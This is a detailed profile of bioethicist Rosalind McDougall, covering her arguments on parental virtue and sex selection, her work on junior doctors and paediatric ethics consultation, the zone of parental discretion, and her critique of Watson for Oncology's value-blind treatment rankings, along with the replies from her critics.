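# Rosalind McDougall, bioethicist at the University of Melbourne

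## Genetics, philosophy and the ethics of having children, to 2010

Rosalind McDougall is Professor in Health Ethics at the University of Melbourne. She works in bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. Her staff page, *Prof Rosalind McDougall*, lists 98 scholarly works. Readers from computing or AI policy are likely to know just one, *Computer knows best?* (2019), about software that recommends medical treatments. In it, she warned that such software could bring back a style of medicine in which the expert decides, unless its designers let each patient's values shape the recommendations.

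A few terms recur throughout her work. Clinical ethics is the part of bioethics that deals with decisions about patients in hospitals and clinics. Paternalism means making decisions for competent people, for their own good, regardless of what they want. Patient autonomy is a patient's right to make medical decisions according to their own values. In shared decision making, doctor and patient choose a treatment together, using both the doctor's medical knowledge and the patient's values.

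McDougall came to hospitals later. Her early papers are about genetics, and about what people may do before they have a child.

McDougall took a double degree at Melbourne, majoring in genetics and philosophy. In *Associate Professor Rosalind McDougall*, an interview for her faculty at the university, she said she was interested in where the two subjects meet and in the ethical issues that genetic technologies raise. She then studied philosophy at Mansfield College, Oxford. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission, a British body that pays for students from other Commonwealth countries to study in the UK, funded her research. A biography on AMiner, a site that collects researchers' profiles, dates her BPhil (Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy) to 2005 and gives its subject as a virtue ethics approach to reproductive technologies.

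One paper from McDougall's Oxford years draws on both halves of her degree. Genetic counsellors and policy makers often speak of a person's "right not to know" their own genetic information. In *Rethinking the 'right not to know'*, McDougall (2004) asked what a right would have to be for this to count as one. The phrase seems to assume that a right is an interest that other interests cannot outweigh. She tested this assumption on hypothetical cases and concluded that the interest in not knowing does not have that priority. It could be a right only in a scheme where rights carry little moral weight. Since most people think rights carry considerable weight, she advised caution in using the phrase. A year later she examined the word "harm" in a similar way.

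### The argument against sex selection

In November 2003 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment in the UK, recommended that clinics offer sex selection only for a clear medical reason, such as avoiding a genetic disease that affects one sex. Its review mainly covered sperm sorting and preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests embryos before placing one in the womb. In *Acting parentally*, McDougall (2005) agreed with the philosopher John Harris that the HFEA had relied on something closer to market research than to ethical analysis. The HFEA's documents mentioned ethical objections such as playing God, gender discrimination and a skewed sex ratio. McDougall proposed a further objection, which she limited to places like the UK, where the sexes are relatively equal.

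McDougall criticised procreative liberty, the view that people may make their own reproductive choices unless these seriously harm others. The legal scholar John Robertson made the classic case for it, arguing that reproduction is so central to a person's identity and dignity that the freedom to procreate is an important moral right. The HFEA had endorsed the same principle, writing that the state should intervene only to prevent serious harms.

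It is hard to show that the child is harmed in such cases. Suppose a couple uses sperm sorting to have a girl, and her life is well worth living. Without it, they would have had a different child or none, so they have not made her worse off. This is an example of the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. A choice that determines who is born cannot make that child worse off if the child's life is worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* introduces the problem as a challenge to the idea that the interests of the individuals affected could alone settle when having a child is permissible.

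McDougall concluded that anyone who judges reproduction only by whether it harms the child must set an absurdly low standard for what is acceptable. Such a person could not object, on the child's behalf, to deliberately creating someone destined for a life of abuse, or someone whose illness will make life almost entirely suffering. The abuse example is enough to support her argument, but the illness example is shaky, since a life of almost constant suffering may well not be worth living, and then the non-identity problem does not arise.

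Her alternative came from virtue ethics, a family of theories in which character comes before rules and consequences. On these theories an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. But which traits are virtues? Here she followed the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, for whom virtues are the traits that help human beings flourish (live well), given certain facts about human life that nobody can change. People cannot avoid pain and danger, for example, so they need courage. McDougall rewrote both claims for parents:

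- An act is right if and only if a virtuous parent would do it in the circumstances.
- Parental virtues are character traits that help the child flourish, given fixed facts about human reproduction and child rearing.

The rewriting depends on two assumptions. The first is that the main purpose of parenthood is the child's flourishing. Parents also have children for their own sake, but McDougall thought the assumption allowed for this because a parent's wellbeing contributes to the child's. The second, more contentious assumption is that someone can act as a parent before there is a child. She argued that nobody can want a son without wanting to be a parent, so a person who selects for sex has already taken on the project of parenthood and is subject to its standards. She drew on the disability scholar Simo Vehmas, who had argued that the decision to procreate itself puts people morally in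 a parent's position.

McDougall based her argument on the fact that children are unpredictable. Even if scientists knew every gene involved in hair colour, sunshine could still change the colour of an eight-year-old's hair, and an accident can blind a child whatever his or her genes. A child whose parents do not accept whatever comes risks losing contentment and self-esteem, and the parents may stop enjoying the child. She concluded that acceptance is a parental virtue, just as courage is a human one. She thought people already believe this, since they would think very badly of parents who cut off a daughter because she developed leukaemia.

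A parent's acceptance has limits, since a mother need not put up with a child's violence towards her. McDougall left open exactly where those limits fall, because she only had to show that a child's sex is within them. To do so, she imagined a bacterial infection that turns one-year-old girls into normal boys and boys into normal girls. Parents who rejected their daughter once she had become a son would surely act wrongly, she argued. She concluded that a good parent accepts a child's sex, and that a person who will only parent a child of one sex fails to act as a good parent would.

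The case is clever but reveals a difficulty. The argument started from the unpredictability of children, yet sex is one of the few traits that parents can know long before birth and that normally doesn't change afterwards. McDougall needed an imaginary microbe to make it unpredictable. The parents in the story also turn away from a child they already have, whereas people who sort sperm aren't turning away from any particular child.

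McDougall concluded that sex selection is wrong even though it harms no one. In her view the act itself is wrong, and it remains wrong even if the daughter is happy and well loved. She did not settle whether merely having the preference is blameworthy.

One objection she considered was that if good parents accept their children whatever they are like, they must welcome any child and never end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of severe disability. McDougall replied that acceptance is one parental virtue among several. Because children depend on adults for a long time, commitment is also a virtue, as is concern that the child's opportunities reach a certain level. These virtues can conflict with acceptance and sometimes override it. She therefore claimed only a presumption against sex selection, which might be overridden to avoid a sex-linked disease, or in a society that treated women and men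 radically unequally. The reply works, but without some account of how to weigh the virtues, the theory gives no firm answer in the cases where prospective parents most need one.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a couple who select for a girl but would gladly raise any girl, whatever she is like, are accepting enough. McDougall allowed that their choice is less troubling than that of parents who want a particular kind of girl, but she still called it wrong because they made parenthood conditional on sex, and later acceptance cannot undo that. This reply mostly restates her conclusion and gives no new reason to someone who doubts that acceptance matters before a child exists.

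She acknowledged the limits of her argument for policy. The HFEA had said that only serious harm justifies interference, and she had described a wrong that involved no harm. The regulator therefore could not use her argument to defend its restrictions while keeping its commitment to procreative liberty, and would have to give up either the restrictions or the commitment. She preferred that it give up the commitment, and her closing sentence suggested that looking beyond harm provides a basis for restriction. She reached this conclusion too quickly, because many wrongs should not be illegal and she offered no principle for deciding which harmless wrongs a state may forbid.

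### Three virtues and a deaf couple

McDougall (2007), in *Parental virtue*, a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, turned the argument about one practice into a general framework for judging the creation of children. She now named three virtues and said that there might be more. The fullest account of them is by the Japanese philosopher Takehide Kashiwaba, in *"Choosing for Disability" and Parental Virtue*. Each virtue answers to a fact about reproduction:

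- *Acceptingness*, because a child's characteristics are unpredictable.
- *Committedness*, because children depend on others for a long time.
- *Future-agent-focus*, because a child will become a moral agent who makes his or her own choices. Good parents keep as many options open as they can, an idea close to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future.

McDougall tested the framework on a real case that American newspapers reported in 2002. Duchesneau and McCullough, a deaf lesbian couple who regarded deafness as a cultural identity, had looked for a sperm donor likely to give them a deaf child, and succeeded. According to Kashiwaba, McDougall saw no problem with the couple's committedness, since they fully intended to bring the child up. She hesitated over future-agent-focus because deafness closes off some jobs and most music, but the child would grow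 up in a signing community able to offer a good education. She concluded that the choice was wrong because it lacked acceptingness, as the couple had rejected hearing, which is compatible with a flourishing life.

This verdict also provided a test, missing from the sex selection paper, for which traits parents should accept. Under this test, parents should accept traits that are compatible with flourishing and may work against others, such as extreme violence. Much of her argument from then on depended on what flourishing requires.

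Two years later she changed her mind about the couple. In *Impairment, flourishing and the moral nature of parenthood*, McDougall (2009) kept the virtues but changed the account of flourishing. On the universal understanding, the same characteristics are compatible with flourishing for every child, while on the environment-relative understanding they vary with the family in which the child grows up. Parents shape almost everything about a child's early surroundings, and fitting into those surroundings matters to the child. Where the parents and their friends sign, she argued, hearing might not be compatible with flourishing, while deafness would be. She concluded that the couple had not acted against acceptingness and that their choice was justified.

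### What the critics got right

Colin Farrelly, a political philosopher who had argued from virtue ethics that some genetic enhancement is morally required, doubted that acceptance is a parental virtue. Farrelly (2008) pointed out in a blog post, *Is "Acceptingness" A Parental Virtue?*, that children have no fixed set of characteristics to accept. A good parent of a three-year-old wants the child to change, and takes steps to prevent stunting, illiteracy and bad company. Farrelly saw no reason to exclude genetic changes, and thought that treating cystic fibrosis before birth, or lowering a child's lifetime risk of cancer, would be virtuous too. He thought two simpler objections were enough against a controlling parent who tries to use genetics to produce the next Picasso, namely that the parent believes nonsense about genes and stifles the child's own future.

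Much of this criticism does not apply to McDougall's view. She had already denied that acceptance means leaving every trait as it is, and by her 2007 test parents should not accept stunting or illiteracy. Farrelly's simpler complaints also do not apply to the couple who would love any girl. They hold no false belief about genetics, because clinics really can select for sex, and they have no life plan for their daughter. Either they do nothing wrong, which is a respectable view, or something like acceptance has to explain what they do wrong. Farrelly is stronger on how much McDougall could infer from unpredictability. Height, intelligence and cancer risk are all unpredictable "to some extent", so which of them parents may try to influence has to depend on the idea of flourishing rather than on unpredictability.

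Other writers did use the virtue. *Ethical problems with ethnic matching in gamete donation* uses it to criticise clinics that match sperm and egg donors to parents by ethnicity so that the family will look alike. According to the paper, this practice suggests that the parents' willingness to accept a child depends on how the family will appear in public.

Kashiwaba challenged McDougall's step from parents to prospective parents. A couple might try for a boy, get a girl and be delighted with her. The philosopher Stephen Wilkinson had already argued that a preference before birth does not logically commit anyone to an attitude afterwards. Kashiwaba went further, objecting that McDougall could not distinguish this couple from one that abandons its daughter for being a girl. That seems unfair, since McDougall could say that both couples went wrong before the birth and only the second went wrong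 again after it. But Kashiwaba's explanation of why acceptance sounds so compelling is persuasive. The cases that move people, like the daughter with leukaemia or the child whom the infection changes, involve rejecting a particular child. Choosing a donor or sorting sperm rejects no one, while testing embryos and discarding some comes closer to doing so. Kashiwaba suggests that people become parents by degrees, and that acceptance demands more of them as they do. McDougall's reply to the "any girl" couple does not address this, and that is the most serious gap in the 2005 argument.

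Carla Saenz, a bioethicist, replied to McDougall in *Bioethics* in 2010, concentrating on the selection of children with impairments. She found no unequivocal answer in the 2007 paper, whereas Kashiwaba reads it as condemning such selection; presumably Saenz gave more weight to the hesitation over the deaf child's future. Her main charge was that McDougall begged the question in the 2009 chapter. As Saenz reconstructed the argument, McDougall claimed that a couple with an impairment may justifiably select a child who shares it, and then took this claim to reveal that flourishing requires characteristics specific to the child's environment. But the claim about the couple is what is in dispute. Saenz added that the argument did not do justice to virtue ethics, and she questioned how far virtue ethics could settle such cases.

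The charge of circularity succeeds only in part. In Kashiwaba's account, McDougall had a reason for the environment-relative view that does not presuppose a verdict on the couple, which is that children benefit from communicating easily with the people around them. That is true, but it supports less than she needed, because a hearing child of deaf parents can learn to sign. Kashiwaba, with reference to Saenz, doubts that deafness is necessary for a child to belong in such a family, though it may help. Unless hearing hinders the child's flourishing, the couple still seem to have rejected a trait that a good parent would accept.

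A bigger problem is what the new view permits. If deaf parents may choose a deaf child for the sake of fit, hearing parents may choose against one for the same reason, as McDougall acknowledged in the chapter. Kashiwaba, adapting an example of Saenz's, imagines a family of uneducated craftsmen who refuse their child an education because learning does not suit a craftsman's life, and it is unclear what McDougall could say against them. Kashiwaba also applies the point to sex selection, where McDougall began. In a family that hands down a traditional performing art only from father to son, a boy fits the environment, so the parents may select for one. McDougall's 2005 argument allowed exceptions only where some other virtue outweighed acceptance. Under the new view, acceptance itself gives no reason against the choice, so her original case against sex selection fails for any family whose way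 of life favours one sex.

She could have avoided this problem by returning to the universal understanding and her harsher judgment of the couple, or by saying which features of a family's environment count. She seems to have published neither answer, nor any direct reply to Saenz or Farrelly. In 2010, the year of Saenz's article, Melbourne awarded her a PhD on the ethical challenges that junior doctors face. She told a University of Melbourne interviewer that she had finished at Oxford "eager to do more practical kinds of ethics work". When she later returned to reproduction, she wrote about the autonomy of the people making the choice.

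## Junior doctors, hospital ethics and disputes with parents, 2008 to 2018

McDougall's practical work began with doctors just out of medical school. In *The ethical junior*, McDougall and Sokol (2008) reviewed research on house officers (British doctors in their first year after qualifying) and found a wide range of everyday ethical problems, from telling patients the truth to working in poor conditions. In *The junior doctor as ethically unique*, McDougall argued that junior doctors need separate study because they are responsible for patients but are also learners under someone else's authority, and because the hospital depends on their labour.

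McDougall's doctoral thesis, *The ethical challenges associated with medical internship and residency* (2009), combined a literature review, interviews and philosophical analysis. She interviewed fourteen junior doctors from six Melbourne hospitals, all in their first four years of work. They described giving treatment they thought was futile, being discouraged by seniors from disclosing errors, and asking for help that never came. Some were unsure whether to report unrostered hours. McDougall used the interviews mainly to find problems worth analysing, and fourteen are too few to show how common those problems are.

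In this analysis, McDougall extended the approach of her papers on parental virtue, where she had asked what makes someone good in the role of parent. A junior doctor is at once a doctor, a subordinate team member, a learner and a hospital employee. Each role has its own virtues, and McDougall understood the doctors' problems as conflicts between these virtues. For instance, if a consultant wants to keep an error quiet, loyalty to the team conflicts with honesty towards the patient.

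As with parental virtue, a list of virtues does not settle which should take priority. McDougall's later advice was more definite. In *Futile treatment, junior doctors and role virtues* (2011), she wrote that a junior doctor who thinks a treatment is futile should always find out why the team is continuing it, and should raise any concerns with seniors even when that is hard. Sometimes the junior should take the matter further. In a 2009 paper based on one intern's story, she argued that juniors may know what is right and still struggle to do it under the pressures of a hospital. She wanted medical schools to teach students how to act on their ethical decisions as well as how to reach them. One story is weak support for changing a curriculum, though it does illustrate the problem.

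### Ethics consultation at a children's hospital

According to a biographical note for her talk *The zone of parental discretion* (2023), McDougall has provided clinical ethics support to hospitals in Melbourne since 2008, including six years at the Royal Children's Hospital. There she worked through the Children's Bioethics Centre, which the hospital runs jointly with the university. Over the same decade she became a senior lecturer at Melbourne. The Australian Research Council gave her a fellowship, the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, to study when health professionals should override parents' decisions. In 2018 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, named her one of its Top 5 researchers in the humanities and social sciences.

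McDougall's colleagues at the centre included Lynn Gillam, its academic director, and Clare Delany. Gillam trained in philosophy at Oxford and took a PhD in bioethics at Monash University. Her Federation Press biography credits her with more than 200 ethics consultations in ten years. Delany was the hospital's clinical ethics associate by 2012 and later wrote about disputes over rehabilitation and about teaching ethics to clinicians.

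In a clinical ethics consultation, ethicists help clinicians think through a patient's case. McDougall and Lauren Notini, a researcher at the same centre, described the process in their 2016 study *What kinds of cases do paediatricians refer to clinical ethics?* Any staff member could refer a case, though almost all referrals came from senior paediatricians. About six to eight people from a panel of about 40 staff met the team treating the child within a day or two. The group discussed the options but made no binding decisions. Parents and patients did not usually attend, and some never knew the meeting had taken place.

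McDougall and Notini reviewed the records of all 184 referrals to the service from May 2005 to December 2014. Each separately assigned every case to one category, and they agreed on 165. In the most common type, 26% of cases, the team was unsure what care to offer. In 22%, parents disagreed with the doctors' recommendations. The service received about 20 referrals a year, while a survey of 44 American children's hospitals had found a median of eight consultations. The records did not show whether a referral had changed a child's care.

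The 22% is surprisingly low, since Gillam had said in a 2012 talk to hospital staff, *The ethics of disagreement between treating team and parents*, that about 70% of referrals involved disagreement with parents. Part of the gap comes from the study's 65 routine referrals, which doctors made for every patient considering certain controversial treatments. Without those, disagreements with parents make up about a third of referrals. Gillam also counted differences of opinion that fell short of conflict, and McDougall and Notini probably classed some of these as uncertainty. By either count, much of the service's work was helping doctors decide what they thought should be done.

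### When may doctors override parents?

McDougall and Notini had already reviewed ethicists' views on the disputes. For *Overriding parents’ medical decisions for their children* (2013), they searched four sets of databases and three anthologies for work published between 1982 and 2012, then followed up the references. They found 72 publications, 20 of which defended a detailed framework, and identified nine frameworks. They treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or by a prominent academic press as sufficient evidence of quality, so the review describes the positions without assessing the strength of the arguments.

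| Central idea | When the parents' decision may be overridden |
|---|---|
| Harm | Refusing treatment puts the child at significant risk of serious harm, and seven further conditions hold |
| Basic needs | The parents fail to provide for the child's basic needs |
| Best interests | The parents choose a harmful or unreasonable option |
| Medically reasonable alternatives | The parents reject every option with reliable evidence of benefit |
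| Responsible thinking | No responsible way of thinking could support the choice |
| Reasons others could refuse | The parents refuse highly beneficial treatment for reasons that other reasonable people could reject |
| Rational parent | The parents cannot rank the options by their own values, or their choice guarantees harm |
| Costs and benefits | Treatment benefits the child by more than it costs, counting costs to other people |
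| The child's capacity to decide | The child does not share the refusal, or does not base it on stable values |

McDougall and Notini found "a substantial consensus" that harm should decide when the state may intervene. This finding depends partly on reading the concern with basic needs as a concern about harm, which is plausible, but the cost-benefit approach is harder to read that way. They also saw that their own question had been ambiguous, since "overriding" could mean questioning parents, pressing them to change their minds or going to a state agency. Only the state can order parents to accept treatment, so a standard for state intervention left open what doctors should do about a choice that is clearly worse for the child but not harmful enough for a court.

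In *Doctors' "judgements" and parents' "wishes"* (2014), McDougall and Gillam argued that the usual vocabulary favours doctors over parents. People in hospitals and writers on ethics tend to say that doctors make judgements and parents have wishes. A judgement implies expertise and reasoning, while a wish sounds like only a preference. Yet many parents reason from an idea of what a good parent would do, and they know their own family life, just as doctors know medicine. Calling the parents' view a judgement gives doctors a reason to ask how the parents reached it, though it doesn't make the view a good one. McDougall's own earlier review had used the same language in asking when doctors may override "the parents' wishes".

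### The zone of parental discretion

The centre answered the open question with the zone of parental discretion (ZPD), the range of parental decisions that may not be best for a child but are not harmful enough to override. The University of Melbourne credits Gillam, McDougall and Delany with devising it, while Priscilla Alderson, a British sociologist of childhood, calls it Gillam's concept.

Gillam seems to have originated the zone of parental discretion in discussion with colleagues, and McDougall seems to have helped turn it into a published theory. Gillam used the phrase in the title of a 2010 editorial and presented a full version of the idea at the 2012 talk. Her slides list the ethics staff of the hospital's response group, including Delany but not McDougall. In *Zone of Parental Discretion* (2021), a Pediatric Ethics Podcast interview, Gillam said that the idea had grown out of case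 meetings over two or three years. McDougall, Delany and Gillam edited *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* (2016), a book for clinicians with 26 case studies, and McDougall is named first on both chapters that set out the concept.

In its published form, the procedure has five questions:

1. What do the parents want?
2. How would carrying out their decision affect the child?
3. Would those effects probably amount to significant harm?
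4. How would resisting or overriding the parents affect the child?
5. Would that harm the child more than the parents' decision would?

Harm here means a serious setback to the child's interests, a definition from Joel Feinberg. Those interests go beyond physical health. If the answer to the third question is no, the decision is inside the zone and doctors should accept it. In *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*, an article for The Conversation, McDougall gave the example of parents who prefer an operation that is not the best available but is very likely to work. Parents who refuse the physiotherapy their child needs to walk again are outside the zone.

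McDougall wrote there that doctors should override such a refusal, but the full procedure lets a decision outside the zone stand if fighting the parents would hurt the child more than the decision would. The steps on Gillam's 2012 slides leave out this comparison and go straight from a harmful decision to changing the parents' minds, with legal action as a last resort. Including the comparison is an improvement, since a court battle or a forced separation can itself harm a child.

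In a 2016 review of *When Doctors and Parents Disagree*, the barrister Scott Aspinall described a case from the book that shows how much judgement such disputes require. A ten-year-old girl with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability has trouble swallowing and is grossly undernourished. Her parents refuse any kind of feeding tube because they fear she will become too heavy for them to care for at home and will lose the pleasure of eating. In the clinic she seems happy and giggles.

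If the doctors followed the parents' decision, she would remain undernourished, with the risks that brings, but would avoid the procedure. She would also keep eating meals and probably keep living at home with her siblings. The third question is how this compares with what would happen if she had the tube. If going without it would seriously set back her interests, the refusal is outside the zone. The doctors must then ask whether a fight with her parents would harm her more than continued undernutrition.

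Aspinall gives no verdict, and the facts do not settle the case. Much depends on whether the parents are right that they could not manage a heavier child. If a hoist or paid help would let her stay at home, the best argument for refusing the tube largely disappears, and her undernutrition looks like serious harm. If she would have to leave her family, the refusal is much easier to defend. The procedure does not answer this question, but it leads the doctors to ask it. It is the most important question in the case, and they would miss it if they discussed only her weight.

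The procedure is less suited to cases where parents request treatment. Notini's chapter concerned otoplasty, surgery to pin back prominent ears, and one case involved a two-year-old boy whose parents wanted to spare him future teasing. The operation usually requires a general anaesthetic, according to Healthdirect's *Pinnaplasty (child)*, but it would probably not seriously set back his interests. On the third question alone, the request seems to fall inside the zone. However, according to the Royal Children's Hospital's page *Ear surgery Otoplasty*, the hospital does not accept referrals for children under five, and most surgeons advise waiting until the child wants the change.

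Granting a parent's request for surgery requires the surgeon to operate, whereas accepting a refusal only requires holding back. Gillam raised this problem in the podcast interview, using the example of parents who wanted their child's leg amputated when surgeons might have saved it. The ethics group thought the decision was probably within the zone of parental discretion, but the surgeon thought it was wrong. Gillam concluded that a clinician's own integrity has to count as a separate consideration. Doctors can therefore use the zone to judge when to leave a parent's decision alone, but they are not obliged to carry out a decision just because it falls within the zone.

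### Harm or best interests?

Doctors traditionally ask what is in the child's best interests. McDougall gave two reasons for asking about harm instead. First, a child's wellbeing includes freedom from pain, a long life, relationships and play, and there is no straightforward way to add these up. Second, parents have a whole family to look after, and may reasonably choose something less than ideal for one child.

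Gillam's experience supports the first reason. In some of the hospital's hardest cases, a child with severe brain damage depended on a ventilator, and doctors wanted to let the child die but the parents refused. The ethics group found it difficult to say that death was in the child's best interests, but much easier to agree that a sedated child with little or no awareness was not suffering. Gillam acknowledged that asking about harm still left some doubt, because clinicians worried that the child might be suffering without showing it.

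Alderson made the most detailed criticism of the zone in *Children's consent and the zone of parental discretion* (2017). She doubted that it could make decisions clearer, since nobody can identify a serious setback to a child's interests without first working out what those interests are. She also thought that it caricatured the older test as demanding a perfect outcome. Such a test would be useless for the many very sick children whose options are all bad, and sensible people do not apply it that way. And no one had shown that using the zone leads to better outcomes for families.

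Alderson is right about the evidence, because McDougall could report only that some clinical ethicists found the idea helpful. Alderson is partly right about clarity. Doctors can often rule out harm without ranking the treatments, just as people can often tell that neither of two schools would harm a child without knowing which is better. This is a good answer when the parents' choice is clearly safe, but near the boundary, as with the feeding tube, doctors still have to weigh the same interests.

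The charge of caricature is also partly justified, and McDougall and Notini's review helps to support it. They had reported that Loretta Kopelman, a leading defender of best interests, does not require parents to do what is absolutely best. She would let the state intervene only when a child faces serious harm, and would then use best interests to decide on the treatment. Her threshold for intervention is very close to the zone's. McDougall's complaint therefore applies better to how hospitals use the phrase "best interests" than to how its most careful defenders use it. The phrase does invite confusion, and in *The theorisation of 'best interests' in bioethical accounts of decision-making* (2021), a survey of 57 sources, Giles Birchley found the theory behind it unclear and rarely spelled out.

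The deeper disagreement is about parents. In Alderson's view, parents have rights over a child only so far as these serve the child's interests, and the rights shrink as the child matures. Gillam held that parents also have claims of their own, including a right not to sacrifice their needs completely. McDougall likewise wanted doctors to balance the child's wellbeing against the parents' autonomy. Everyday family decisions support Gillam and McDougall. Parents move house for work or spend money on a sibling, and few people think each such choice must be best for every child.

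In *Book reviews* (2016), for the journal of the New South Wales Bar Association, the barrister Richard Weinstein complained that the book never mentions the courts' power to settle these disputes, though he accepted that the editors may have left the courts out on purpose, to concentrate on what happens in hospitals. Courts apply a different test. When a judge authorises a blood transfusion against the parents' religious objections, the decision rests on the child's welfare and best interests. Doctors who take a case to court because it falls outside the zone will therefore have to argue it on that basis.

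Alderson's most damaging criticism is that the book largely ignores what children think. Its cases include a 13-year-old with cancer who finds physiotherapy painful and a 15-year-old whose mother asked for cosmetic surgery on her daughter's genitals. In Alderson's earlier research, one girl of short stature chose agonising surgery to lengthen her legs, and another refused treatment and wanted people to accept her as she was. An adult who estimated the harm to either girl without asking her could easily get it wrong.

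Gillam does state in her slides that the procedure assumes the child is not competent to decide. This answers the objection for babies and for teenagers who can decide for themselves, but many children are somewhere in between. A seven-year-old may be unable to weigh up an operation and still know a great deal about what frightens or hurts her. Doctors could consider her account when answering the second and fourth questions without giving up the zone, though the five questions include no instruction to do so.

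Alderson also objected that ethicists who hear about families only from doctors are likely to adopt the doctors' point of view. McDougall and Notini's account of the meetings supports her objection, since parents were usually absent. They explained that clinicians had set up the service to support one another, and it did not mediate between doctors and families. That is a fair reason for its design, but McDougall and Gillam had warned that a single word like "wishes" can bias a discussion against parents. Leaving parents out of the discussion seems likely to bias it more.

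### Fertility before chemotherapy

Chemotherapy can leave a child infertile. Surgery beforehand may preserve the chance of having children later, but the family has to decide while facing cancer, and the patient may be too young to know whether he or she will want children. Practice varied between hospitals, and the surgery was controversial outside them. Doctors at the Royal Children's Hospital therefore routinely asked the ethics service to review these cases, which partly explains the sharp rise in referrals between 2012 and 2013.

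McDougall developed what the University of Melbourne describes as the world's first ethical framework for deciding about a child's future fertility. She had worked on reproduction before, but these decisions affect the later choices of a child who already exists. The zone of parental discretion can help doctors judge whether parents may refuse the surgery, but the doctors must first decide whether to offer it. In 2021 Gillam said the service still reviewed every case involving a child who had not reached puberty.

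## The 2019 paper on medical AI and the replies to it

On 1 July 2018 McDougall's research assistant, Cade Shadbolt, searched Google Scholar for articles on artificial intelligence or machine learning in the top 15 bioethics journals. Only eight articles from the previous decade dealt with the ethics of using AI in patients' medical care. McDougall cited this figure in *Computer knows best?* as evidence that bioethicists had hardly begun to discuss the technology.

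She presented the work that October at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities meeting in Anaheim, California, and it appeared in the March 2019 issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. She declared that she had no specific grant for it, and thanked Shadbolt and seven other people for conversations about AI. She does not seem to have said publicly why she took up the subject. Her earlier work, including the zone of parental discretion, was about doctors and families and did not involve computers.

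### How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

McDougall's main example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for a particular patient. It took details such as age, test results and the type and stage of cancer from the patient's medical record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system, which could also draw on more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). For each treatment, the doctor could open the relevant studies and a list of side effects.

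In *Computer knows best?* McDougall objected that the patient's values played no part in this ranking. She called the values behind it generic because they were the same for every patient, although some people with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy and others want only comfort. She also called them essentially covert, because nothing in the system encouraged doctors or patients to notice that the ranking depended on values. They might therefore assume that the top treatment was simply the right answer.

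She was less careful about what the ranking measured, writing in one place that Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival and in another that it aimed to maximise lifespan. Disease-free survival is the time a patient lives after treatment without the cancer returning, whereas lifespan also includes the time after a relapse. A drug can delay a relapse without lengthening life. The slip barely weakens her argument, since choosing between the two measures is a value judgement.

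The basis of the ranking may have been harder to state than either measure. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which presents an investigation by the health news site STAT, compared Watson to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In Watson's case, the people behind the machine were a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who entered their own recommendations. The rankings probably reflected those doctors' views on survival, side effects and much else, so "covert" is a better description than McDougall's own account suggests.

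An example with invented numbers shows how a patient's values can reverse a ranking. Treatment A is harsh and treatment B is mild.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected months of life | 30 | 24 |
| Months with severe side effects | 10 | 2 |
| Value if a month with severe side effects counts as half a good month | 25 | 23 |
| Value if such a month counts for nothing | 20 | 22 |

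A system that maximises lifespan ranks A first for every patient. But suppose a patient thinks a month with severe side effects is worth a fraction *w* of a good month. Treatment A is then worth 20 + 10*w* good months and B is worth 22 + 2*w*, so A is better only if *w* is more than a quarter. Two patients with the same cancer and the same test results can disagree about *w* without either making a medical mistake.

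McDougall argued that the patient's values should determine how Watson ranks treatments from the start. She thought it was not enough for doctor and patient to discuss values once they have the list, because that makes the patient's values a secondary consideration. She thought a system that gave a single recommendation would be even worse.

In principle the order of the list should not matter, because a patient with all the figures can work out that B suits her wherever it appears. McDougall's reply is plausible, but it depends on how people behave in a clinic, and she gave no evidence about that. A patient who sees A in green and B in amber has to argue against the computer's ranking and perhaps against her doctor. If B is in red, the doctor may never mention it.

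### Value-flexible AI

Designers already had a method, called value sensitive design, for building human values into technology. They ask whom a product will affect and which values are at stake, study the people who will use it, and look for technical features that support those values. McDougall pointed out that these designers mostly worked with values that a community or profession shares. One writer on care robots, for example, wanted to design them around attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. These values cannot settle the choice between A and B, because patients who share all four may still differ over *w*.

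McDougall therefore called for value-flexible AI that could rank options by the individual patient's values. She found a precedent in value sensitive design. Amid bitter disputes, the designers of an urban development simulation had let each group state its own values and judge the options by them. Her contribution was to argue that medicine needs this kind of flexible design, which already existed.

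She also thought such a system could improve on ordinary practice. She cited research that found few health professionals consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences. Software that asked about a patient's goals before ranking anything would prompt a conversation that many doctors skip. This is the most attractive part of the paper, but McDougall did not say how the system would work, including how it would handle changes in a patient's priorities during an illness or disagreements between doctor and patient. Finding *w* would also be difficult, since few people who have just learned they have cancer know how much a month of severe nausea matters to them.

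*Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024), a review of 115 studies, presented McDougall's idea as a way to avoid some conflicts of values. Its example is a navigation aid for people with dementia, which could have one setting for users who put safety first and another for those who put freedom first. That works when two users want different things, but a person who wants both safety and freedom still has to choose a setting or have someone else choose it.

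### Di Nucci's objections

Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, thought that McDougall had exaggerated the threat. In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), he placed her argument among "techno-apocalyptic" warnings about killer robots and self-driving cars. McDougall rejected the description in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, a one-page reply that the journal published in June 2019. She said her view was that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision making. This was accurate, as she had asked for better medical AI in her original paper and had never suggested that hospitals do without it.

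Di Nucci first objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning. In his view, AI imitates human abilities, while machine learning does calculations that no human could do. He said that Watson used machine learning, and that calling it AI made it sound more frightening than it was. His distinction is unusual, because most researchers treat machine learning as a branch of AI. McDougall had defined AI broadly, as a computer system that can do tasks involving observing, evaluating information and reaching decisions, and Watson fits that definition.

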